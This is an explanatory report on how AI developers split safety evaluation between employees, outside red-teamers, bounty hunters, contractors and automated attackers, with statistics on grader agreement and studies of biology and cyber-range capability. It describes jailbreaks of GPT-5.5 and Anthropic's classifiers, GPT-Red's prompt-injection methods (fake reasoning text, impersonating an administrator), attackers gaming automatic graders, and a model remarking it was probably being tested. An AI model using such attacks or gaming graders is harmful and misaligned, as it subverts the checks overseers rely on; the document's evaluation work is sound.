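Davies drew such conclusions from results across many systems. Testers had broken every system, so the useful measure was how much effort each one took. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies concluded that better resistance comes from engineering investment in safeguards. A developer that saw its own models become more capable and safer together could easily have concluded that capability was the cause, and it would have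 had no way to separate the effect of capability from that of safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute has a similar advantage in measuring what models can do. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the trend. Because it had results from two rival companies, the institute could see that the jump wasn't limited to one of them. These results measure capability, not attacks, but they help a developer decide which attacks to worry about next.

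An outside team that finds a weakness in one developer's safeguards can also check whether a competitor's have the same weakness, if its contracts allow it. An in-house team usually learns of a competitor's weakness only after someone publishes it.

Large companies can get some of this breadth internally. Microsoft's red team tested more than 100 products, far more variety than most testers will meet, although one company chose and built them all. Developers could also share their tests. Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the model's system card, suggests that every laboratory should run all the tests that any of them runs, which would make the results comparable. This would help with known attacks but do less to find new ones, because a shared test contains an attack that somebody has already found.

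Outsiders also bring different assumptions. According to CSET, the threat model sets the limits of a red-teaming exercise because it determines which tests are in scope and what counts as harm. In-house testers often share a threat model with the people who designed the safeguards, so if the designers overlooked a type of user or a way of using the product, even skilled testers are likely to overlook it too.

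### Why OpenAI invites outsiders

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons: outsiders discover new risks, find ways around safeguards, supply knowledge that the company lacks, and make the results more credible by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

Outside red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used the data to build a safeguard and a test for it. With DALL-E 2, outside red-teamers found a category of requests that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before releasing the system. In both cases outsiders were doing attack research, which people commonly propose reserving for employees.

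The fourth reason is less convincing given how OpenAI runs its campaigns. The company decides who joins, which version they test and what instructions they get. Afterwards, it decides which findings break its policies, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. An outsider on these terms can find a flaw that employees missed, but the company still decides how serious it is.

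Ahmad and colleagues also say that internal teams are the better choice for exploring a model early and for testing where intellectual property or legal restrictions make outside work impractical. Early exploration by employees can give outsiders some guidance on where to look. OpenAI therefore treats the in-house team as the first to search and outsiders as the second, who may widen or redirect the search.

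An in-house team can also turn outside work into routine tests. GPT-4 generated many more prompts from examples that red-teamers had written for DALL-E 3, and OpenAI used the generated prompts to build automated tests. Red-teaming campaigns like these are expensive, and OpenAI could rerun the tests without paying the red-teamers again.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5

The UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, found a serious weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI had given the institute a set of malicious cyber queries and asked it to test the safeguards. Expert red-teamers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to OpenAI's system card, the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every query in the set, including in longer sessions where the model worked as an agent.

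OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute, which had found the flaw, could not verify that the final configuration worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

OpenAI also ran separate campaigns with outside red-teamers. It reports that the final launch configuration blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak that these campaigns had found and OpenAI had verified. This suggests that the repairs worked against known attacks, but we don't know what the institute's experts would have found in another six hours. That question is more important for a developer because real attackers also adapt.

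OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds that the institute's red-teamers built a custom harness to strengthen their attack. OpenAI concludes that a test of safeguards should match the adversary. Testers who use only simple prompts may miss how severe an attack becomes once someone builds better tools for it, while testers with a far larger budget than any real attacker may exaggerate the danger.

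Employees could have built a similar harness, so the case doesn't prove that insiders couldn't have found the flaw. Cost doesn't easily explain why the flaw was still there either, since six hours of expert work is cheap for a company preparing a major release. OpenAI's testers may have been looking elsewhere, or they may have known of related weaknesses and expected another layer to catch them. Either way, the company learned something from people who didn't share its assumptions.

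### Two public tests of Anthropic's classifiers

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they find. Anthropic used bounties to test its constitutional classifiers twice within a few months and got different results.

For the first test, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red-teaming contractors and newcomers. Participants had to get a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long challenge to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons.

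| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Nobody in the invited bounty got answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak, even though Anthropic accepted answers with half the detail that an unprotected model would give. That is impressive given how many hours participants spent trying. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have released it in that form. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also acknowledge that participants had no reason to improve an attack once it met the half-detail standard for payment.

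Anthropic would have recorded no complete success if it had closed the public challenge after five days. On the sixth and seventh days, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack because participants got immediate feedback from an automatic grader and the company didn't update the classifiers during the week. The public and invited tests also differed in their questions and participants, so the different outcomes don't establish that a public crowd is better than an invited one.

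Participants also found flaws that Anthropic had not set out to test for. One report in the invited bounty looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to an implementation error, which let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Many of the highest-scoring reports succeeded mainly by exploiting the grading rubric, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation itself was probably the weakest part of the system. An in-house team that had designed both the safeguards and the grading might well have overlooked that weakness.

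The software developer Simon Willison criticised Anthropic for setting a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because an attack that works on only some of the questions can still reveal a worrying gap. The figures give his objection some support, since they show partial successes that the headline result leaves out. Of the 113 reports in the invited bounty, nine gave substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions by the half-detail standard. None answered more than five when answers had to match the full detail of an unprotected model.

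The invited bounty cost about $20 per estimated hour of searching ($13 to $29 across the range of estimates). Specialists on contract would charge far more. A bounty is cheap because most participants earn little or nothing, but that also means the developer can't direct them. They may all try the same popular methods and leave a less promising part of the system untested.

Anthropic's later work shows that an unsuccessful bounty may prove little. Cunningham and colleagues report that in further testing of the original design, red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or about one per 53,000. After Anthropic's researchers changed the design, the next test turned up two in 226,000, or about one per 113,000. This looks like an improvement, but two findings are too few to give a reliable rate.

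Anthropic then built a cheaper version. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for it, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on a further version without finding a universal jailbreak. Since the previous version had a universal jailbreak that its bounty missed, a developer should take this result as a sign that attacks have become harder to find, and should keep paying people to look for them.

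OpenAI runs a bounty of this kind for GPT-5.5. Researchers can submit universal jailbreaks if they are invited or their application is accepted, according to the system-card passage quoted by Zvi. Such screening gives a developer some control over who handles dangerous answers, but it also excludes some people who might have found an attack.

### Where a second team adds most

The case for in-house work is strongest early in a model's development, when safeguards change from week to week and an outsider's report may be obsolete by the time it arrives. Employees can go from suspecting a weakness to fixing it within days. They should also diagnose why an attack worked and write the fix, since both require knowledge of the system that few outsiders have. For the same reason, the developer can do the first retest itself.

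An outside team is most useful once the safeguards are nearly final. By then the in-house team has dealt with the weaknesses it thought of, and any that remain are more likely to lie outside its assumptions. The developer should book the outside team for two periods, one to search for weaknesses and another to attack the repaired version. The GPT-5.5 test had no successful second period, and a developer under pressure to release will be most tempted to drop that period.

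Deciding how much to tell the outsiders is harder. A list of known weaknesses saves them time but directs them towards places the in-house team has already searched. A developer could withhold the list for the first half of their time, then share it. The developer should also let them attack the grading and the surrounding software, given what participants found in Anthropic's bounty. After release, a bounty can bring in people the developer would never have thought to hire.

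Automated search doesn't remove the need for a second team. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time automatically searching for universal jailbreaks, and it still used outside testers.

If both teams search the same system separately, the developer can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws they missed. Biologists use this method to count animals. The estimated total is the number of flaws the first team found multiplied by the number the second team found, divided by the number both found. Suppose employees find 12 flaws, outsiders find 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The teams have found 16 different flaws out of an estimated 20, which leaves about 4 undiscovered. If only 2 flaws appear on both lists, the teams have found 20 different flaws out of an estimated 60.

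The estimate is rough because it assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the teams specialise in different kinds of attack, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The estimate also depends on someone deciding whether two different prompts exploit the same flaw, and a developer can judge this well only if it still employs people who know how to find flaws.

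## Contracting out or automating the repetitive work

Once testers have turned an attack into a fixed test, somebody has to run it on every new version of the model, write variations of it and grade the answers. The common proposal is to give this work to contractors. Software can now do much of it, so a developer has to decide whether each task needs a contractor, a program or an employee.

### The repetitive tasks

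Running a fixed test set on each checkpoint is the easiest task to automate. A script sends the prompts and saves the answers. A person needs to check the run only when something breaks, because a crashed tool can make a model look less capable than it is.

Writing variants takes more thought. The writer rewords a known jailbreak, changes the role-play or substitutes another forbidden question to find out whether a fix stops the attack or only its original wording. Translation also takes thought, because the translator has to preserve the slang or euphemism that made a prompt work. A clumsy translation may get a harmless answer and make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

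Grading takes up most of the human hours. Timing skilled people on each task takes fewer, but METR's measure of task length depends on it. The people being timed must not have seen the task before, which rules out the employees who designed it.

Fixed tests also become less useful over time. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model how well a test question separates strong models from weak ones as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty and c is the capability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, so testers learn little from a question once it is far too easy. The variable z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked into training data or become a target that developers tune their models for. A question with z = 0.5 separates models half as well as it would with z = 0, whatever its difficulty.

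In this model, a contractor who reruns the same capability test on every checkpoint charges the same price each time but provides less and less information. Esposito and Zhang add that many annotators can write easy replacement questions, but few experts can write hard ones. They assume that the cost of hard questions rises at an increasing rate, and their labour data come from a single platform, micro1. Tests of known jailbreaks stay useful longer, because a later change to the AI model can always make an old jailbreak work again.

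### How to hand the work over

A handover starts with a rubric that someone other than its author can apply. The hamel.dev guide recommends defining pass and fail clearly, with examples. It also suggests asking an expert to think aloud while reviewing a few outputs, which brings out criteria the expert would not have thought to write down. In a safety rubric, the most useful examples are borderline cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives most of the instructions.

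The rubric should also specify what graders record. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI usually asks its outside red-teamers to record the prompt and the answer, the type of harm, a risk level on a set scale, and how they chose that level. With those notes, staff can tell whether a grader misread the rubric or understood it and disagreed.

Staff and contractors then grade a pilot batch separately. They compare grades, discuss the differences, revise the rubric and repeat until agreement is consistently high. Each round needs new outputs, since graders who have just discussed a batch will agree about it even if the rubric is no clearer. Each batch also needs plenty of harmful outputs, and a random sample from a well-defended model may contain almost none.

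Once the real work begins, staff mix in hidden items, which are outputs whose correct grade they already know. They need more than a few, because a grader who misses one harmful output in five would still get all five of five hidden harmful items right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%), but would get all 20 of 20 right only about 1% of the time. Staff should agree on the correct grades before using the items, and replace the items before graders learn to recognise them.

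Hidden items show how graders handle clear cases. The developer checks how they handle ordinary ones by having two people grade a share of the outputs without seeing each other's marks. A more senior grader settles the differences.

Graders also need a way to report things the rubric doesn't cover. For example, a grader checking answers about weapons might notice that the model wrote that it was probably being tested. A grader paid a fixed price per transcript loses money by stopping to report this. The contract should therefore include payment for that time and name an employee who will read the reports.

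Finally, staff regularly regrade a sample, which should include some old work. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) describes a large version of this check, in which 40 people rated each of 990 chatbot conversations on 24 safety characteristics. The researchers repeated this four months later with a pool of 96 raters, only 19 of whom took part in both rounds. A developer could put a few hundred old outputs back in the queue every few months. If the same outputs now get harsher grades, the graders have changed, and an apparent rise in harmful answers may have nothing to do with the model.

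### Measuring agreement when harm is rare

Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between two graders, and it corrects for agreement expected by chance. In this invented example, teams A and B grade the same 400 outputs.

| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| A: harmless | 15 | 330 | 345 |
| Total | 45 | 355 | 400 |

The teams agree on 30 + 330 = 360 outputs, so their raw agreement, pₒ, is 90%. But both teams call most outputs harmless, so they would often agree even if they handed out their grades at random. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement, pₑ, and divides by the most that was left to achieve:

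κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Team A calls 55 of the 400 outputs harmful (13.75%) and team B calls 45 harmful (11.25%). By chance, both would say "harmful" for 0.1375 × 0.1125 = 1.5% of outputs and "harmless" for 0.8625 × 0.8875 = 76.5%. The expected chance agreement (pₑ) is therefore about 78.1%, so κ = (0.900 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) = 0.119 / 0.219, or about 0.54. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

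Raw agreement is misleading here because most of the outputs are harmless and easy to label. A contractor who marked all 400 outputs harmless without reading any would agree with team A 86% of the time, but with a kappa of 0. At least one team called 70 outputs harmful, and both teams called only 30 of those harmful. The model's rate of harmful answers is therefore 7.5% if the developer requires both teams to call an output harmful, and 17.5% if one team is enough.

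Kappa also depends on how common harmful outputs are. Suppose two graders each catch 90% of harmful outputs, wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half the outputs are harmful, their kappa is about 0.72. If one in twenty is harmful, it falls to about 0.41, even though their raw agreement rises from 86% to 90%. A contract that sets a single pass mark for kappa would therefore penalize graders for working on a safer model. The developer should compare kappas only between batches with a similar share of harmful outputs.

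Small pilots also give imprecise results. The margin of error on the kappa of 0.54 is roughly ±0.13 with 400 outputs and would be about ±0.27 with 100. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the graders are right, since two teams can make the same mistake. The hidden items are meant to catch these shared mistakes.

### Why careful graders still disagree

People agree much less about safety than the invented teams did. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, of 0.24 for a set of chatbot safety ratings and 0.27 for ratings of toxic comments. Raters agreed most about politeness, but alpha was still only 0.44. The safety data had about 123 ratings per item, so a shortage of raters doesn't explain the low figure.

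Some of the disagreement among raters follows their backgrounds. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

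The researchers chose that one conversation as an illustration, and the two groups had only 23 and 25 members. Across the whole set of safety ratings with the alpha of 0.24, people's backgrounds only weakly predicted their answers. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* suggests that this is because judging harmfulness is complex. A more varied pool of graders therefore won't eliminate disagreement, but it can stop one group from outvoting the others on every question. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) found that the crowd workers who labelled one dataset of offensive posts were 82% White and 4% Black. A majority vote in such a pool could easily have rated the lynching conversation as safe.

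A developer that keeps only the majority grade can't see later where graders disagreed. Keeping each person's grade takes almost no extra work and lets staff look for outputs that split the graders. Some splits come from a vague rubric, which staff can fix. Others come from real disagreement about what counts as harm, which the developer has to settle itself because it is a question of policy.

### When the human grader is a language model

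Contract workers can also hand the job to a chatbot without telling anyone. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise research abstracts. The researchers estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a classifier that detects machine-written text.

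The study is three years old, and summarising is the kind of task where workers are most tempted to use a chatbot. Veselovsky and colleagues say it is unclear how far the result extends to other tasks. Still, chatbot use could be harder to detect in grading, because a worker who only clicks "harmful" or "harmless" leaves no text for a classifier to examine.

Contractors' undisclosed use of AI does more damage in safety work than in most other jobs. A worker who pastes a hazardous transcript into a public chatbot has leaked it. If two graders secretly use the same model, their grades will agree, which raises kappa (a measure of agreement between graders) even though the second grade is no longer an independent check. If people use AI during a timed task meant to provide a human baseline, the developer compares its model with people who had a model's help. A developer can reduce the risk by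 having contractors work on a locked-down system and by offering an approved model that they can use openly.

An in-house team could also use a language model directly instead of a contractor. According to *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025), recent studies found that language models matched or beat crowd workers on many text tasks. But those studies mostly used simple labelling tasks and seldom tested complex judgement.

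### What the work does to people

Red-teamers and graders spend their days with material that most people would avoid. Pretending to be someone who wants to abuse a child or incite a massacre may be worse than reading about it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) collects red-teamers' reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. In one study it cites, people felt worse about themselves the better they were at the work.

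Knowing that the other party is a machine doesn't fully protect people from stress. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew wasn't real. They still showed physical signs of stress, though less when the learner communicated only by text.

Nobody has good figures for how many red-teamers suffer lasting harm. The nearest evidence comes from social media content moderators. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which 93% had moderate to severe distress, and distress was higher among those who saw disturbing material more often. However, moderators see real victims, and the people Anthropic surveyed during an early red-teaming project felt positive about the work. The risk probably varies a great deal with the subject matter and the hours worked.

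Contracting out tends to move this burden to people with less protection. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes growing efforts to shift red teaming from employees to outside vendors, often overseas, where labour protections are harder to enforce. The essay offers observations by researchers at Microsoft and no new data. One example is an early Anthropic project in which several hundred untrained crowd workers both provoked the model and graded its answers. Giving those two jobs to different people would reduce each person's exposure and stop people from grading their own success.

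Employees aren't fully protected either. Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment. But contractors often lack health insurance that would pay for treatment, and confidentiality agreements can leave them unsure whom they may talk to.

Pendse and colleagues borrow their proposed protections from other professions:

- Actors "de-role" after playing a disturbing character. Red-teamers could use a separate computer profile for the work and discuss afterwards how it felt, as well as what they found.
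- Managers of social workers vary their caseloads. A red-team manager could rotate people between subjects.
- Some journalists who handle traumatic images treat exposure like a dose of radiation, and learn the signs that tell them when to stop.
- News organisations employ people who know the work and can spot distress. Former red-teamers could do the same for AI companies.

There is no evidence from trials on red-teamers for these measures, but most are cheap. A developer that uses contractors has to write them into the contract, along with paid time for debriefing and a right to decline a subject. Otherwise, a vendor that competes on price has an incentive to leave them out.

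### GPT-Red

OpenAI has built a model, GPT-Red, that automates part of a red-teamer's job. It specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the target model will read, such as an email or a web page. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it by self-play, in which attacking and defending models improved by competing with each other.

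Each round of training starts with an ordinary task for a defending model, such as searching the web. The system picks a place for the attack, such as one search result, and a goal, such as making the defender upload private data. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. Automatic checks then reject any final attack that a realistic attacker couldn't have carried out. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes its task.

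In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training it against many defenders at once made it search for each one's particular weaknesses. One of its later attacks inserts text that resembles the target's private reasoning, so the target acts as if it had already thought the matter through.

#### What OpenAI compared it with

The main comparison in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), uses scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people attacked AI agents. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios and people succeeded in 13%.

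This result overstates what the special training achieved, because GPT-Red could try each attack on the target and revise it before submitting. GPT-5.5, which didn't have that training, did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without querying the target, and much better when it could. OpenAI took the human attacks from the competition, so the result doesn't show how GPT-Red would compare with experts who had the same tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red isn't universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it doesn't consider.

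A second test separates the effect of training from the effect of tools. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same harness to attack a coding agent in ten data-theft tasks, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept going. So a smaller developer can probably get much of the benefit by giving an ordinary model repeated access to the target. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it used for the same stage of training for one of its recent main models.

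OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack a working AI-run vending machine in its office, built by Andon Labs. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. This was the most realistic test, but it covered only one system.

#### How far anyone has checked the results

OpenAI ran all of these tests and isn't releasing GPT-Red, so outsiders can't repeat them without its help. It also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and a model trained against one attacker will naturally resist it. Wallace and colleagues tried to allow for this by keeping the strongest attacks, some whole datasets and all of agentic coding out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these held-back sets, and 89% in the best case. It also resisted every human attack from the 2025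 competition, but people wrote those before GPT-5.6 existed, so they couldn't adapt them to it.

The measured success rate depends heavily on which attacks are used. OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are placed in the user's own message, succeeded against GPT-5.6. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) puts the figure at just under 23% for some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts it at about 3.8% for a set of "stronger" injections. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 98% chance in 100.

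Automatic grading also caused problems. In the human-attack test, the grader recorded one successful attack against GPT-5.6, but a person who inspected it found that it had failed. In training, attackers learned to exploit the grader. One defender had instructions not to output Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading code counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols and recorded a successful attack, although nothing harmful had happened. Wallace and colleagues describe such tricks as common.

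GPT-Red had less training on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, jailbreaks and images. MIT Technology Review reports that it isn't good at back-and-forth attacks, which people manage easily, and that people still find attacks it misses. OpenAI presented the fake-reasoning attack as GPT-Red's discovery, and an unconnected team of researchers also found it at about the same time.

Other automated attackers appeared in 2026, including MUZZLE, which attacks AI agents that browse the web, and PISmith, which tests defences against prompt injection. OpenAI's headline comparison covered only GPT-5.5 and people, so it doesn't show whether GPT-Red is better than MUZZLE or PISmith.

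### Which work still needs people

Contractors are no longer the natural choice for running fixed tests, since a script does it more cheaply and exposes the model to fewer people. Writing variants is also being automated. According to MIT Technology Review, one of OpenAI's methods is to give GPT-Red an attack that a person came up with and ask it for all the variations. People still do the inventive work, much as the common proposal recommends, but GPT-Red does the repetitive work instead of a contractor. This doesn't make the evaluation more independent, because the developer now controls the attacker and the grader as well as the model.

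Contractors remain useful when a task needs a kind of person the developer doesn't employ. The clearest case is timing how long people take to complete tasks. When an attack needs translating, a model can write the first draft and a native speaker can check whether it still makes sense. A model can also grade the plain cases, while people grade the outputs it flags as harmful, outputs on which two automatic graders disagree, and any result that could decide whether the model being tested has crossed a danger threshold.

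People also have to read some of the outputs that the grading model passed as harmless, or nobody will learn what it misses. If a person reads 300 of these outputs, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no mistakes about one time in twenty. Among 20,000 such outputs, a 1% error rate would mean 200 missed harmful answers.

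Employees should do part of this reading themselves and also inspect a sample of the successful attacks. The Chinese-characters trick would have looked like progress to anyone who saw only the success rate. Jessica Ji of CSET told MIT Technology Review that it would be very useful to know where human testing is most needed. A developer can start to find out by recording which kinds of output its staff regrade most often.

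Automation reduces how much disturbing material people read, but it could make each hour of reading worse. In the kappa example, most of the 400 outputs are harmless, but a grader who reads only the 70 that somebody flagged sees almost entirely harmful or doubtful material. Limits on exposure should therefore count disturbing outputs as well as hours.

The remaining work also requires more knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, people will need more expertise to judge how dangerous an answer is. Almost anyone can recognise a racist insult, but a grader without specialist knowledge can't tell whether a laboratory protocol would work.

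## Tests that need outside specialists

Most developers need outside help with some evaluation tasks, such as running a biology laboratory with beginners, building a realistic company network to attack, or identifying which facts about nuclear weapons are secret. The common proposal for dividing the work covers attack research and routine execution, but not these tasks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, specialist knowledge is what outsiders most often add to a developer's own testing capacity. Developers that hire specialists when needed don't have to keep a large team for every possible risk.

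A developer that lacks the skill to run a test may also be unable to tell whether an outside specialist ran it well. Contract grading mostly avoids this problem because staff can regrade a sample of the contractor's transcripts.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Language models do well on written biology tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A developer can run a test like this itself, but the scores don't show whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work.

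Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial to test whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The others also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type that doesn't cause disease.

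Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. None of these differences was statistically significant. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably.

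The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people completed the core sequence. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete it. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Still, relying on expert opinion instead of the trial would have given the wrong answer. Specialists had predicted a completion rate of 12%, and experienced forecasters had predicted 27%. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after people saw the trial's results and each other's estimates.

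#### Who supplied what

Active Site supplied the laboratory, the participants, the ethics approval and a system that hid each participant's group from the people scoring the samples. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the work with grants. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, and the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies helped with the design and operations. The trial also needed models without their usual safety classifiers, which ordinary customers can't get.

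The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to one of its authors (METR, 2026). Developers launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. Participants received GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late for either to affect much of the trial. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Developers usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, so no trial of this kind could have informed the release of the models it tested.

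The METR account proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quick tests used at each release are still a good guide. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants and laboratory are in place. The proposal works only if the developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, so it is of little use for a model whose weights anyone can download.

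#### Could a developer have judged the trial?

A developer's statisticians could have checked much of the analysis, because the researchers registered their plans in advance and published their code. Judging the biology required someone who could read a laboratory notebook. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans assessed the biology with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), and changed the interpretation of one important step.

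Bad advice from the models probably explains more of the failures to make the correct DNA than the original analysis suggested. That analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right DNA fragments. Only 12 of them made the correct DNA, a success rate of 21%, which suggested that poor lab skills were the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong fragments, and the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41%.

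This correction is worrying for a developer because a shortage of hands-on skill might protect the public for years, whereas bad advice from models protects it only until the models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The reanalysis appeared in November 2026, nearly nine months after the paper.

### Simulated company networks

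Cyber evaluators can test a model on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. Unlike a capture-the-flag exercise, which tests one skill at a time, a range tests whether a model can combine many skills over a long attack. In "The Last Ones", a range built by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent has to steal data from a company's protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), testers measure the agent's progress by nine milestones and allow up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

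By May 2026, models were solving The Last Ones and a second range, "Cooling Tower", both of which had weak defences. The institute then spent five months building "Zero Energy", a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but in December 2026 the institute announced that two had.

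| Range | Model | Runs solved | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 6 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

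These are impressive results, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One of the usual Windows defences was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute acknowledged the models had in effect started from inside the network. The test is therefore better evidence of what the models can do after getting in than of whether they can get in.

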